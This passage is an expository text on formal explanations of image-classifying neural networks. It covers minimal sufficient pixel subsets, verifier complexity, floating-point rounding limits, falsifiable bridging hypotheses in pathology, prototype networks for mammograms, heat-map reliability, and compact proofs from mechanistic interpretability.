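Rerunning the density network on a few hundred brightened mammograms would show only how it grades those images. A proof can cover every image in a stated range, even if there are infinitely many. Computer scientists use such proofs to find a set of pixels that is enough to fix a network's output, and they call the result a formal or abductive explanation. In terms of the DN model, it is a deduction of the output that omits unneeded facts about the image.

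### A deduction from fewer pixels

Write $\kappa(x)$ for the class that the network gives an image $x$, and let the range $R$ be the set of images that the proof has to cover. A set $S$ of pixels is a sufficient subset for image $I$ if

$$\kappa(x') = \kappa(I) \quad \text{for every } x' \in R \text{ with } x'_i = I_i \text{ for all } i \in S.$$

A set $S$ of pixels is sufficient if, when those pixels keep their values, the class stays the same however the other pixels vary within the range. The set of all pixels always meets this definition, so *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) also requires that no smaller set inside $S$ meet it. A sufficient subset that satisfies this second requirement is minimal.

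The deduction of the output then runs:

- $G$: The network puts every image in $R$ that agrees with $I$ on $S$ in class $c$.
- $C_S$: The pixels of $I$ in $S$ have these values.
- $C_R$: Image $I$ is in $R$.
- $E$: The network put $I$ in class $c$.

$G$ is general, supports counterfactuals and follows from $L_1$ and $L_2$. It is also a law-like statement that connects a pattern in the image with a class, and nobody has yet supplied a statement of this kind for the density network.

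Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find a minimal subset by deletion:

1. Fix every pixel at its value in $I$.
2. Free one pixel, so that it can take any value in the range, along with any pixels that are already free.
3. Ask a verifier (a program that proves or refutes statements about all inputs in a range) whether the class can now change.
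4. If it can, fix the pixel again and keep it in the subset. If it can't, leave the pixel free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every pixel has had a turn.

The nine-pixel network is small enough to do this by hand. "Dense" wins when the four window values add up to more than 1.2. Image $I$ has a white two-by-two square in the top right corner and is black elsewhere, and we let every free pixel take any value between 0 and 1. Going through the pixels in reading order gives:

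| Pixel | Lowest possible sum when it is free | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | Leave free |
| Top middle | 1 | Keep |
| Top right | 1 | Keep |
| Middle left | 2 | Leave free |
| Centre | 1 | Keep |
| Middle right | 1 | Keep |
| Bottom left, middle and right | 2 each time | Leave free |

The four white pixels are therefore a minimal sufficient subset. They guarantee a sum of at least 2, and allowing any one of them to vary lets the sum fall to 1. The premises no longer include the irrelevant black pixels.

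Each pixel in the subset also comes with a counterexample, an image on which the class changes. For the top right pixel, it is image $I$ with that corner black. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VeriX* that these counterexamples take no extra computation, because the verifier has to find one before the algorithm keeps a pixel. A reader therefore gets some information about what would have changed the output as well as what guaranteed it.

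### How a verifier covers every image

A verifier treats the pixels as unknowns and looks for a contradiction, since it can't try infinitely many images one by one. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) encodes the network with its weights and biases, the range of the inputs, and the claim that the class is not $c$. Any values for the unknowns that satisfy all three describe a counterexample, and if there are none, the class can't change.

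The ReLU steps make this search hard. Once we know which ReLUs output zero and which pass their input on unchanged, the rest of the network is linear and easy to solve. The nine-pixel network has four ReLUs, one for each window, so there are at most $2^4 = 16$ cases. ResNet-18 applies ReLU about 2.3 million times when it processes a standard-size image, so the maximum number of cases has almost 700,000 digits. A good verifier skips most of them. For example, if the pixel values can change only a little, many ReLUs can't switch between the two behaviours, so narrow ranges are usually easier to check.

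For networks built from ReLUs, the verifier's problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. Deletion requires the verifier to solve this problem once for every pixel.

Finding the smallest of all sufficient subsets is harder still. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls such a subset cardinally minimal. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the problem is hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class of problems that probably remain difficult even with instant answers to every NP question. Their method calls the verifier exponentially many times in the worst case.

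A minimal subset can be larger than the smallest one. Suppose all nine pixels of the small image are white. Any two-by-two square of them is sufficient, so four pixels are enough. But if the algorithm frees the centre first, and then the top right and bottom left corners, it ends with the other six pixels. These guarantee a value of 1 in the top left window and 1 in the bottom right window, for a total of 2. Freeing any one of the six reduces the guaranteed total to 1, so the subset is minimal.

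Many verifiers save time by calculating bounds. If a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is 3, their product lies between 0 and 3, and a program can carry such intervals through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for class $c$ is above the highest possible score for every other class, the class can't change. But the intervals are often wider than necessary. For example, when $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

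A verifier of this kind is sound, meaning it never certifies a false statement, but incomplete, meaning it sometimes returns "unknown" when the statement is true. The deletion algorithm then has to keep the pixel, so the subset it returns is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. When Wu and colleagues replaced a complete verifier with an incomplete one on handwritten digits, the average subset grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

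Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network before they check it. They merge nodes that behave alike into one and add an error margin wide enough to cover the nodes it replaces. They prove that any set of pixels sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original, but a set sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the merged network. In their example, fixing the third of three inputs guarantees that the original network outputs the second class. After merging three nodes into one, the program can only establish that the first class scores between 4 and 28 and the second between 17 and 59. These intervals overlap, so it can't tell whether the second class always scores higher. Merging only two of the nodes narrows the intervals to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that it does. Their algorithm therefore starts with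 a heavily merged network and splits nodes again only when necessary.

Testing one pixel at a time is also slow, but freeing several at once because each passed its own test is unsafe. Suppose each pixel in image $I$ can change by at most 0.5. Freeing any single white pixel leaves a sum of at least 1.5, so the output is still "dense", but freeing two lets the sum fall to 1, and the output is then no longer "dense".

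In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) solve this by calculating how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead in the worst case, then freeing as many pixels as they can while keeping the total reduction smaller than the lead. In image $I$ the sum is 2 and has to stay above 1.2, so the total reduction must be less than 0.8. If pixels can move by at most 0.25, each white pixel can lower the sum by up to 0.25 and black pixels can't lower it at all, so the program can free all five black pixels and any three white ones in a single step.

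### From twenty nodes to residual networks

Since 2018, researchers have moved from networks with one small hidden layer to small networks with residual connections. They test them on small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. GTSRB contains German traffic signs and CIFAR-10 everyday objects, both as colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives rounded averages. Its third column shows how much each free pixel could change, as a share of the full brightness scale.

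| Work | Network and images | Allowed change | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | One hidden layer of 15 or 20 nodes, two MNIST digits | Any value | 501 of 784 | 53 s |
| Wu and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 10 nodes, MNIST | 5% | 181 of 784 | 175 s |
| Wu and colleagues | Two small convolutional layers, GTSRB | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
| Bassan and colleagues | Seven hidden layers of 200 nodes, MNIST | Within a fixed radius | 204 of 784 | 122 s |
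| Bassan and colleagues | Two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, CIFAR-10 | Within a fixed radius | 308 | 1,181 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Two small convolutional layers, GTSRB | 1% | 322 of 1,024 | 7 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Two residual blocks, CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | about 550 or 780 of 1,024 | 32 min |

The rows can't be compared directly, because the ranges and computers differ. Bassan and colleagues' subset sizes also come from runs with a time limit, 100 seconds for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, while the times are for runs that finished. Their comparison with ordinary deletion is more reliable because it uses the same verifier. Merging nodes reduced the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. The traffic-sign network still took 10,235 seconds per image, or nearly three hours.

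Boumazouza and colleagues compare their method with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). On the convolutional traffic-sign network, their method took 7 seconds and kept 322 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and kept 338. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, their method kept more pixels than VeriX+ (333 against 313), although they say that their subsets are consistently smaller. The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in size. They also mention a 2023 method by Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz, two of their co-authors, which has proven bounds on the size of the subset but is much slower than VeriX+ and has no public code.

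The residual network in the last row has five convolutional layers, and exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. One round of the budget method freed fewer than six pixels per image. Repeated rounds, each tightening the bounds for the next, freed 476. But Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the complete procedure freed an average of 241 pixels, although it should free at least as many as the repeated rounds alone. The two figures may cover different images, since the lower one is an average over the full dataset. With either figure, the subset contains more than half of the image, and nobody knows how much of it is unnecessary.

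The largest image network in these papers, by number of ReLUs, is an older traffic-sign network with 106,416. Wu and colleagues ran an incomplete verifier on it. Each check took 8.5 seconds on average and each image about two hours and 26 minutes. The resulting pixel subsets were sufficient but not minimal. ResNet-18 has about 22 times as many ReLUs, and its standard input has 49 times as many pixels. Even if each check still took 8.5 seconds, testing every pixel once would take five days.

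The difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of ReLUs that can switch and the number of pixels to test. The number of weights may matter less. One layer of Bassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has about 4.2 million weights, more than a third as many as all of ResNet-18, and their method took about 20 minutes per image.

None of the image experiments in these papers uses medical images, but Ignatiev and colleagues included medical records, among them a breast cancer dataset with nine features per patient. For a small network, minimal subsets averaged 5.15 features and took a fifth of a second to find, while the smallest subsets averaged 4.86. A proof takes little computation with so few features. On the digits, the same computer did not find a single smallest subset within an hour.

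Faster methods estimate sufficiency by sampling. Anchors, a popular one, tries random variations of an input and looks for parts of it that almost always preserve the class. Bassan and colleagues checked its results on 100 images from each dataset. The parts it selected were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the subset isn't sufficient, $G$ is false and the DN argument fails the factivity condition.

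Wu and colleagues report a similar weakness, but their comparison is less fair. They replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images, up to 1,000 times, and only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for MNIST held for every replacement. The 100% they give for their own method applies only to pixel changes of at most 5%, and a replaced background can change pixels by far more.

### What the range leaves in

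How much we can conclude from a proof depends heavily on the range. On the usual scale of 256 shades, a change of 0.5% is just over one shade and a change of 5% is about 13. The traffic-sign result in the table means that the class stays the same if 667 pixels each become about one shade lighter or darker. A range of 0.5% supports at most the conclusion that a barely visible change to a sign's surroundings does not change the class, but Wu and colleagues conclude from their examples that the network can safely disregard the surroundings.

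In image $I$, the four white pixels start with a sum of 2, and each one we free can lower the sum by the size of the allowed change.

| Allowed change per pixel | White pixels that have to stay fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.25 | Any one |
| 0.3 | Any two |
| 0.5 | Any three |
| 1 | All four |

In the first row the sufficient subset is empty, because the sum is still 1.6 even if all four white pixels drop to 0.9. The class still depends on the pixels, but the information about them is now in $C_R$, which states that $I$ lies within 0.1 of a certain image and so gives every pixel's value to within 0.1. When the range is narrow, the premises therefore still include a free pixel's value, only less precisely. They omit it completely only if the pixel can take any value, as in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments.

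Wu and colleagues found the same thing on a handwritten zero. When pixels could change by only 1%, every pixel was irrelevant. They suggest drawing a map that shows the largest change each pixel tolerates and letting the user choose the range. Such a map is more informative than a single subset, though the user still has to justify the range.

If every free pixel can take any value, the proof has to cover images that no X-ray machine would produce, such as a breast with random static across half of it. Some pixels may then be in the subset only because fixing them rules out such images. For the density network, a range based on how much mammograms of the same breast differ between machines or exposures would make more sense, but someone would have to measure those differences first, and they may not fit a simple limit per pixel.

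### Several subsets for one image

*Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that an input can have several minimal subsets. The order in which the algorithm tests the pixels determines which one it returns. For the image with nine white pixels, testing in reading order leaves the centre and the bottom row. Ignatiev and colleagues saw the same pattern on real digits. Their program tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right and kept the lower part of the image, which they admit gives no reasonable hint as to why the network chose that class. They got more natural results by first removing pixels far from the centre, or dark pixels.

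Wu and colleagues first test the pixels that affect the score least. For MNIST, this reduced the average subset to 181 pixels, from 294 when pixels were tested in random order. They propose size as a rough measure of how trustworthy an explanation is, because the smaller subsets also looked more sensible. However, every subset with a valid proof guarantees the output, so size is not evidence that one subset is closer to the truth than another, though it may be a good reason for choosing which one to show a reader.

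Whatever the order, a pixel belongs to every sufficient subset if freeing it while all the others stay fixed can change the class. Otherwise, at least one minimal subset leaves it out. In image $I$, the four white pixels meet this condition, so they are the only minimal subset when pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. In the image with nine white pixels, no pixel meets it, because freeing any single one can't change the class. Several different subsets each guarantee that output, and an explanation that cites only one of them is valid but may give the false impression that the other pixels don't matter.

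Even the most natural subsets may look scattered. In one example, Wu and colleagues' subset for a handwritten 2 includes pixels from the black background as well as the white strokes a person would point to. If the background pixels to the left and in the middle could turn white, the network might classify the digit as a 0 or a 3, so they have to stay black. Including them is correct and somewhat informative, since the absence of a stroke is part of what makes a 2. It is less clear how a radiologist could use several hundred separate pixels from a mammogram. The subsets for convolutional networks tend to be less scattered than those for fully connected ones, which is encouraging for a ResNet, since it is convolutional.

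The proof also doesn't shorten the longest part of the explanans, which is the network's weights. Only about 1.3% of the 11.84 million numbers in the premises for the standard ResNet-18 describe the image. Even if we could remove every pixel, the premises would still contain all the weights, because the verifier needs them to prove $G$. Knowing what particular parts of a network do might shorten such proofs, but the methods described here don't use that knowledge.

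The derivation is also not shorter in general. In the nine-pixel network, the white square gave a shorter argument than the full calculation. For a larger network, calculating one output takes a single pass through the layers, whereas proving $G$ requires ruling out a different output for every image in a range. The proof improves the explanation by removing irrelevant facts about the image, but it usually makes the deduction harder for a person to follow.

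### Rounding in the running program

The proofs above concern a function of real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. A computer usually stores a number in floating-point form, as a limited number of digits and an exponent, and rounds results that don't fit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the program a hospital runs is therefore a different mathematical object from the function the verifier checked.

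In their example, a computer calculates $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ in double precision, a format with about 16 decimal digits. The format can store $2^{53}$ but not $2^{53} + 1$, so working from left to right loses the 1 in rounding and gives 0. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. The same thing happens at $2^{24}$ in single precision, which has about seven digits.

The order of additions matters in practice because fast hardware divides a long sum among many processors and combines their results as they arrive, so the same program can add the same numbers in different orders on different runs. Szász and colleagues cite measurements by Schlögl and colleagues (2023), who found that number format, hardware, parallel processing and shortcuts in computing convolutions all significantly affect a network's outputs. They also cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025) in which changing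 the order of operations was enough to change the class assigned to some inputs.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding, but they can still be sound in theory, meaning correct about the real-number function, without being sound for the program in use. Suppose a verifier calculates the sum above by subtracting first and correctly gets a true value of exactly 1. A machine that adds from left to right returns 0, which lies outside the verifier's bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen with the standard ways of calculating bounds.

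They then tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the computer that ran them. None of the verifiers correctly bounded the outputs of the running programs. Jia and Rinard had made a related attack in 2021, but Szász and colleagues say it works only if the verifier and the running program use different numerical precision. The newer networks don't need that difference.

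These were deliberate constructions, so the results don't show that rounding has ever changed a density grade. Rounding can change the class only when two scores nearly tie, and in an ordinary network the scores usually differ by far more than the rounding error. But a proof that covers infinitely many images may well include some near ties, and nobody can find them all by running the program. An auditor could search for changes of class on the hospital's own machine, and any she found would be real, but finding none wouldn't prove that none exist.

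A true deduction about the machine therefore needs more premises than $G$ and the pixels. One way to write it uses a limit $\delta$ on how far the machine's scores can be from the exact ones:

- $G_\delta$: For every image in $R$ that agrees with $I$ on $S$, the exact score for class $c$ is more than $2\delta$ above every other score.
- $M_\delta$: Whenever a machine of this design runs the program with weights $w^*$ under conditions $K$, on any image in $R$, each score it computes is within $\delta$ of the exact score.
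- $L_2$: The program returns the class with the largest computed score.
- $C_S$: The pixels in $S$ had these values when they reached the network.
- $C_R$: The image was in $R$.
- $C_K$: The stored weights were $w^*$, and conditions $K$ held.

These imply that the machine returned class $c$. Conditions $K$ must now include the number format, the rounding method, and either the order of additions or every order the hardware might choose. For the white square in the nine-pixel network, the score for "dense" is at least 0.6 and the other score is at most 0, so any $\delta$ below 0.3 is small enough. Ordinary rounding errors in such a small network are many orders of magnitude below that. For a network with billions of operations, someone has to prove a value for $\delta$, and no small value would be true for the special networks of Szász and colleagues. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which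 uses a fixed number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because it allows a provable limit on the rounding error.

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-number function. Szász and colleagues describe work by Zombori and colleagues (2021), who exploited rounding errors in the solver that one type of verifier relies on. This problem doesn't add a premise to the explanation, because the grade on the screen doesn't depend on whether the verifier works, just as the truth of the four-colour theorem doesn't depend on the computer that checked the cases. But for a large network, the verifier's answer is the only reason anyone has to believe $G_\delta$, so an auditor would want the verifier to output a proof that a simpler, separate program can check.

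## Experiments that replace weights with fewer, meaningful premises

A proof that certain pixels guarantee the output still has eleven million weights among its premises. A radiologist can't judge whether any of those weights makes medical sense, but she could judge a premise such as "this mass has a spiky edge" or "a quarter of this tissue is tumour". Some researchers look for such premises in existing networks, and others build networks that supply them.

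### Tumour as a premise

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, define an explanation of a network's output as an experimentally falsifiable hypothesis about the physical sample. They trained a network to recognise bowel cancer in thin slices of tissue. For each image, the network calculates an activation map, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and then calculates the class from that map alone. Their hypothesis is that high values mark tumour.

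On a whole slide, a position counts as active if its value is above 0.628, and the slide counts as cancer if more than 5% of its tissue is active. For an invented slide, the deduction is very short:

- $A$: The program puts every slide with more than 5% active tissue in the class "cancer".
- $C_A$: On this slide, 12% of the tissue is active.
- $E$: The program put this slide in the class "cancer".

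A pathologist can't check $C_A$ under a microscope, because activation is a property of the network. The hypothesis about tumour would let her replace it with two premises about tissue:

- $B$: Whenever at least 20% of the tissue on a slide is tumour, more than 5% of it is active.
- $C_B$: On this slide, 26% of the tissue is tumour.

$A$, $B$ and $C_B$ also entail $E$. $B$ is a bridging hypothesis, a general statement that connects a property of the tissue with a property of the network, and it replaces the weights in the derivation.

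The network needed an independent test of this kind because it was trained only with the label "cancer" or "cancer-free" for each image, never with the outline of a tumour. Training rewarded it for activating between 5% and 95% of the tissue in cancer images and none in the others. It could have met that goal by responding to anything that occurred only in the cancer samples, including some trace of how a laboratory had prepared them.

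Schuhmacher and colleagues used an infrared microscope that records 427 wavelengths at every point without dye. This leaves the tissue intact, so they could stain the same slices afterwards in the usual way, and a pathologist marked the tumour and the tissue associated with it. They had 100 samples with cancer and 100 without, and kept a quarter of each for the final test. On the test slides, the program detected every cancer and correctly classified 98.2% of the cancer-free slides.

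Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the active area with the marked area using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 when the areas coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. The average over 25 test slides was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which they call good agreement. The active area was consistently part of the marked area. If it lies entirely inside the marked area and covers a share $r$ of it, the Dice score is $2r/(1+r)$, so a score of 0.63 means that the network activated only about 46% of the marked tissue. The researchers suggest that part of the gap comes from the marking, because the slides that infrared microscopy requires give poorer stained images.

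The statement that tissue is active exactly where it is tumour is therefore false, or at least unsupported, and can't serve as a premise. $B$ requires much less. With 46% of the tumour active, a slide that is 20% tumour would have about 9% active tissue, well above the threshold. With a Dice score of 0.45, one standard deviation below the average, it would have 5.8%, which is barely enough. $B$ is plausible for slides like these, but a single exception would make it false, and 25 slides are too few to rule one out.

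Even if $B$ is true, the deduction works only for slides that contain tumour. If the program wrongly classified a healthy slide as cancer, $A$ and the active area would still entail the output, but no premise about tumour could. The bridging hypothesis does not explain this kind of mistake, but it does explain why the network gets its correct answers, which the weights alone do not.

Such tests are uncommon. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes others that would suit the same hypothesis, such as cutting out the active areas with a laser and checking them for cancer mutations. In the tissue studies Boge and Mosig reviewed, researchers had offered explanations that could be tested this way but had not tested them systematically.

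Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose tools that would make testing easier. One is a slide viewer that lets a pathologist run the classifier on a window that moves across the tissue, to check whether the output changes as it should if an explanation is right. They also use vision-language models, which process images together with text, to measure how predictive an explanation is. In their proof of concept, they could use this measure to tell competing explanations apart. $B$ would need support both from tools like these, which test whether a claim matches the classifier's behaviour, and from staining, which tests whether the map matches the tissue.

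### Stored cases and similarity scores

A network can also have readable premises built into it. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, designed one for masses that a radiologist has already found on a mammogram. It classifies the mass by its margin, which can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with fine lines radiating outwards), and then estimates the probability of cancer. The network stores 11 prototypes, each of which comes from a small patch of a training image: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. It processes a new image as follows:

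1. The convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older network than ResNet, turn the image into a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each.
2. For every position and every prototype, the program calculates the squared distance $d$ between the two lists of 512 numbers and converts it into a similarity, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 9 gives about 0.1.
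3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities into one score, $s_j$.
4. It multiplies the 11 scores by weights and adds them up, which gives one score for each type of margin.

The output is the type with the largest score, so it follows from these premises:

- $P_1$: For every image, the score for margin type $t$ is $\sum_j w_{tj}\, s_j$.
- $P_2$: The network gives every image the margin type with the largest score.
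- $P_3$: This image has the similarity scores $s_1, \dots, s_{11}$.

They contain 33 weights and 11 scores, few enough to check with a pocket calculator. The estimate of cancer needs only one more equation. With $c$, $i$ and $s$ for the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores,

$$y = -16c - 10i + 6s, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y-155)/100}}.$$

If the three scores were −10, −5 and 20, $y$ would be 330 and the probability of cancer about 85%.

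A radiologist can question a specific coefficient in this equation, which she could not do with the weights of a ResNet-18. The coefficient of −10, for example, means that a higher indistinct score lowers the probability of cancer, although radiologists usually treat an indistinct margin as suspicious. That doesn't prove the equation wrong, because the three scores tend to vary together and no coefficient can be interpreted on its own.

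$P_3$ is still opaque. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 14.7 million weights, more than a whole ResNet-18, and deriving the similarity scores from the pixels requires all of them. The short deduction starts in the middle of the calculation. $P_3$ is also easy to misread. A radiologist who learns that a mass resembles a stored spiculated case will compare the two pictures, but $P_3$ means only that two lists of 512 numbers are close together. Each list also depends on an area of the image about 200 pixels across, much larger than the patch that the program displays.

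*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* describes a similar network for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of thin layers of the breast. A radiologist who examined the network's explanations found that they did not match the signs radiologists learn to look for. She suggested that the network might be using a different range of grey values. If she is right, a reader could misinterpret the similarity scores even when they are accurate. The claim that patches with a small distance show the same kind of margin is another bridging hypothesis, and it needs testing as much as the one about tumour did.

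Barnett and colleagues had seen a related problem in their own first version, which used an existing design called ProtoPNet. It had high accuracy in validation but based its predictions on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and the team changed the training to penalise similarity outside the marked areas. The table compares the result with ProtoPNet and with an ordinary VGG-16, whose important pixels they estimated with a heat-map method called Grad-CAM. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the right type gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image of another type.

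| Measure | Barnett and colleagues' network | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for type of margin | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Share of the most active pixels inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Share inside the part of the margin marked as relevant | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The penalty moved the activity into the lesion. Still, 59% of the most active pixels lay outside the part the radiologist had marked, so "the network looked at the margin" is at best a rough description.

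Readable premises may reduce accuracy. For cancer, the network had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists who estimated the probability. The 95% confidence interval for the network's AUROC is 0.74 to 0.94, and the test set of 75 images is too small to show whether the gap between the two networks is real. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers it an open question whether such networks are less accurate and whether they reduce doctors' errors, but he prefers them to heat maps because comparing cases is closer to how clinicians reason.

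Grote also doubts that there is a sharp line between a network with a built-in explanation and one that is explained afterwards. He asks what difference it makes whether a map of important regions sits inside the last layers or on top of them. It makes a large difference to a deduction. Barnett and colleagues' network calculates the margin type from the similarity scores alone, so the scores entail it. A map that a separate program draws afterwards plays no part in the calculation, so the class need not follow from it.

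### Heat maps and surrogates

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it mattered for the output. One simple way to make one is to black out each pixel in turn and record how far the score falls. In image $I$, the four white pixels form a square in the top right corner. Blacking out any one of them lowers the nine-pixel network's score for "dense" by 0.5. The other five pixels are already black, so the heat map shows 0.5 on the square and 0 elsewhere.

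We can change one number in the network so that the score for "not dense" is $-h + 2$ instead of $-h + 0.5$. Image $I$ still scores 0.6 for "dense" but now scores 1.5 for "not dense". The output changes, but the heat map stays the same. Two networks can therefore have the same heat map and output different classes, so the class doesn't follow from the map. Listing more important pixels wouldn't help, because the map omits the rule that turns pixels into a class.

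Some maps contain enough information to recover the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the pixels, so the pixel values add up to it. Anyone can deduce the score from the map, but only because the program computed the map from the score. Erasmus and colleagues' original sketch has the same flaw, because it listed the output among the premises used to deduce it.

ResNet-18 offers a better option because of how it ends. It averages each of its last 512 grids, which have 7 by 7 positions, and passes the averages to the final layer. Since both steps are linear, we can swap them and apply the final layer's weights at each position first. If $M_k(p)$ is the result for class $k$ at position $p$, then

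$$s_k = b_k + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} M_k(p).$$

The grid of values $M_k$ is called a class activation map. For a four-class ResNet-18, the four maps and four biases total 200 numbers, which entail the class when combined with the largest-score rule. But software usually displays a single map, rescaled and converted into colours, and the class cannot be deduced from that picture. The 200 numbers have the same limitation as similarity scores, because they come from the convolutional layers and can be explained only by those layers' weights.

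They could still be a starting point for a bridging hypothesis about density. For example, someone could test whether the maps for the two dense categories have high values where an MRI scan of the same breast shows glandular tissue. Schuhmacher and colleagues made a comparison of this sort when they trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary stained slides and drew its maps with relevance propagation. On ten further slides the maps had an average Dice score of 0.55 against the marked tumour, compared with 0.66 for their own design. (Here the stained slides were also the network's input, so they no longer counted as an independent experiment.)

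A heat map should be interpreted only if it depends on the network it is supposed to describe. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods of producing these maps on chest X-rays. They first measured how well the maps located the disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For air around the lung, the methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained to outline the air scored 0.40. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.16 and 0.52, while a network trained to locate it scored 0.60.

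A map that misses the disease may still be accurate, because the classifier may have relied on something else. A second test avoids this ambiguity. Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. A method fails if its maps stay much the same, because they then can't show what the trained weights did. Five of the eight methods failed on the first set of X-rays and two on the second.

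More recent work has found a similar problem in attention maps, which come from inside the network. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* examines networks that divide a slide into patches and give each patch an attention weight, which scales its contribution to a combined result. The study changed patches of tissue in the slides and recorded how the output responded. In networks that look for spread of breast cancer, attention maps often highlighted regions that had no direct influence on the prediction. This can happen because the network multiplies the attention weight by the patch's own contribution to the class, so a patch with a large weight adds nothing if that contribution is zero.

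Given these results, the 45% in the table above could reflect the network, Grad-CAM or both. Barnett and colleagues conclude from the Grad-CAM figures that the ordinary VGG-16 used information from outside the lesion, but they also warn that Grad-CAM may not match how the network decides. Blacking out the tissue around the lesion would be a more direct test.

A surrogate model fails as a premise for a different reason. The class follows from the surrogate's rule, but the rule isn't true of the network. For example, the rule that an image is "dense" if at least five of its nine pixels are white agrees with the nine-pixel network on 417 of the 512 possible black-and-white images, or 81%. Image $I$ is an exception. It has four white pixels, so the rule classifies it as "not dense", but the network classifies it as "dense".

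### Mechanisms and shorter proofs

The rule about five white pixels was a guess about the network's behaviour, made without looking inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network and try to work out what its parts do. In the nine-pixel network, when images are black and white, each window detects white corners and squares. Its value is 2 if all four of its pixels are white, 1 if three are, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "dense" when the four windows' values add up to 2 or more.

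Knowing this can shorten a proof. Suppose that the right answer is "dense" for images with a two-by-two white square and "not dense" for all others, and that we want to prove how often the network is right. We could run all 512 images, which would show that it is right on 406 of them, or 79%. Or we could reason from the mechanism:

- All 95 images with a white square contain a window with the value 2, so the network gets them right.
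- An image with at most three white pixels can't have three of them in two different windows, because two windows share at most two pixels. The total is at most 1, so the network gets all 130 of these right too.

This proves that the network is right on at least 225 images, or 44%, without running it on any of them. The centre belongs to every window, so if it is black, two windows can have three white pixels each only if the image has at least five. The proof therefore also covers the 70 images with a black centre and exactly four white pixels, which raises the guaranteed accuracy to 58%. It is still much shorter than 512 calculations, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true 79%.

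Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of a few numbers. Roughly, these networks give most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that relied on this mechanism to different degrees, and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and descriptions that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees.

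The main obstacle was that a trained network's weights never exactly fit the mechanism used to describe them, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof can use. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst-case error from each remainder, and these errors add up from step to step. A ResNet-18 has about 3,900 filters, so the problem is likely to be far worse there than in a network that picks the largest of several numbers.

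A guaranteed accuracy doesn't explain any single output, since a network that is right on at least 58% of images may be wrong on the one in question. The steps of the proof are more useful. The step about white squares gives the same short deduction for image $I$ as before, and also identifies the detector, the part of the network that responds to the square. A sufficient subset would identify the same four pixels but not the detector.

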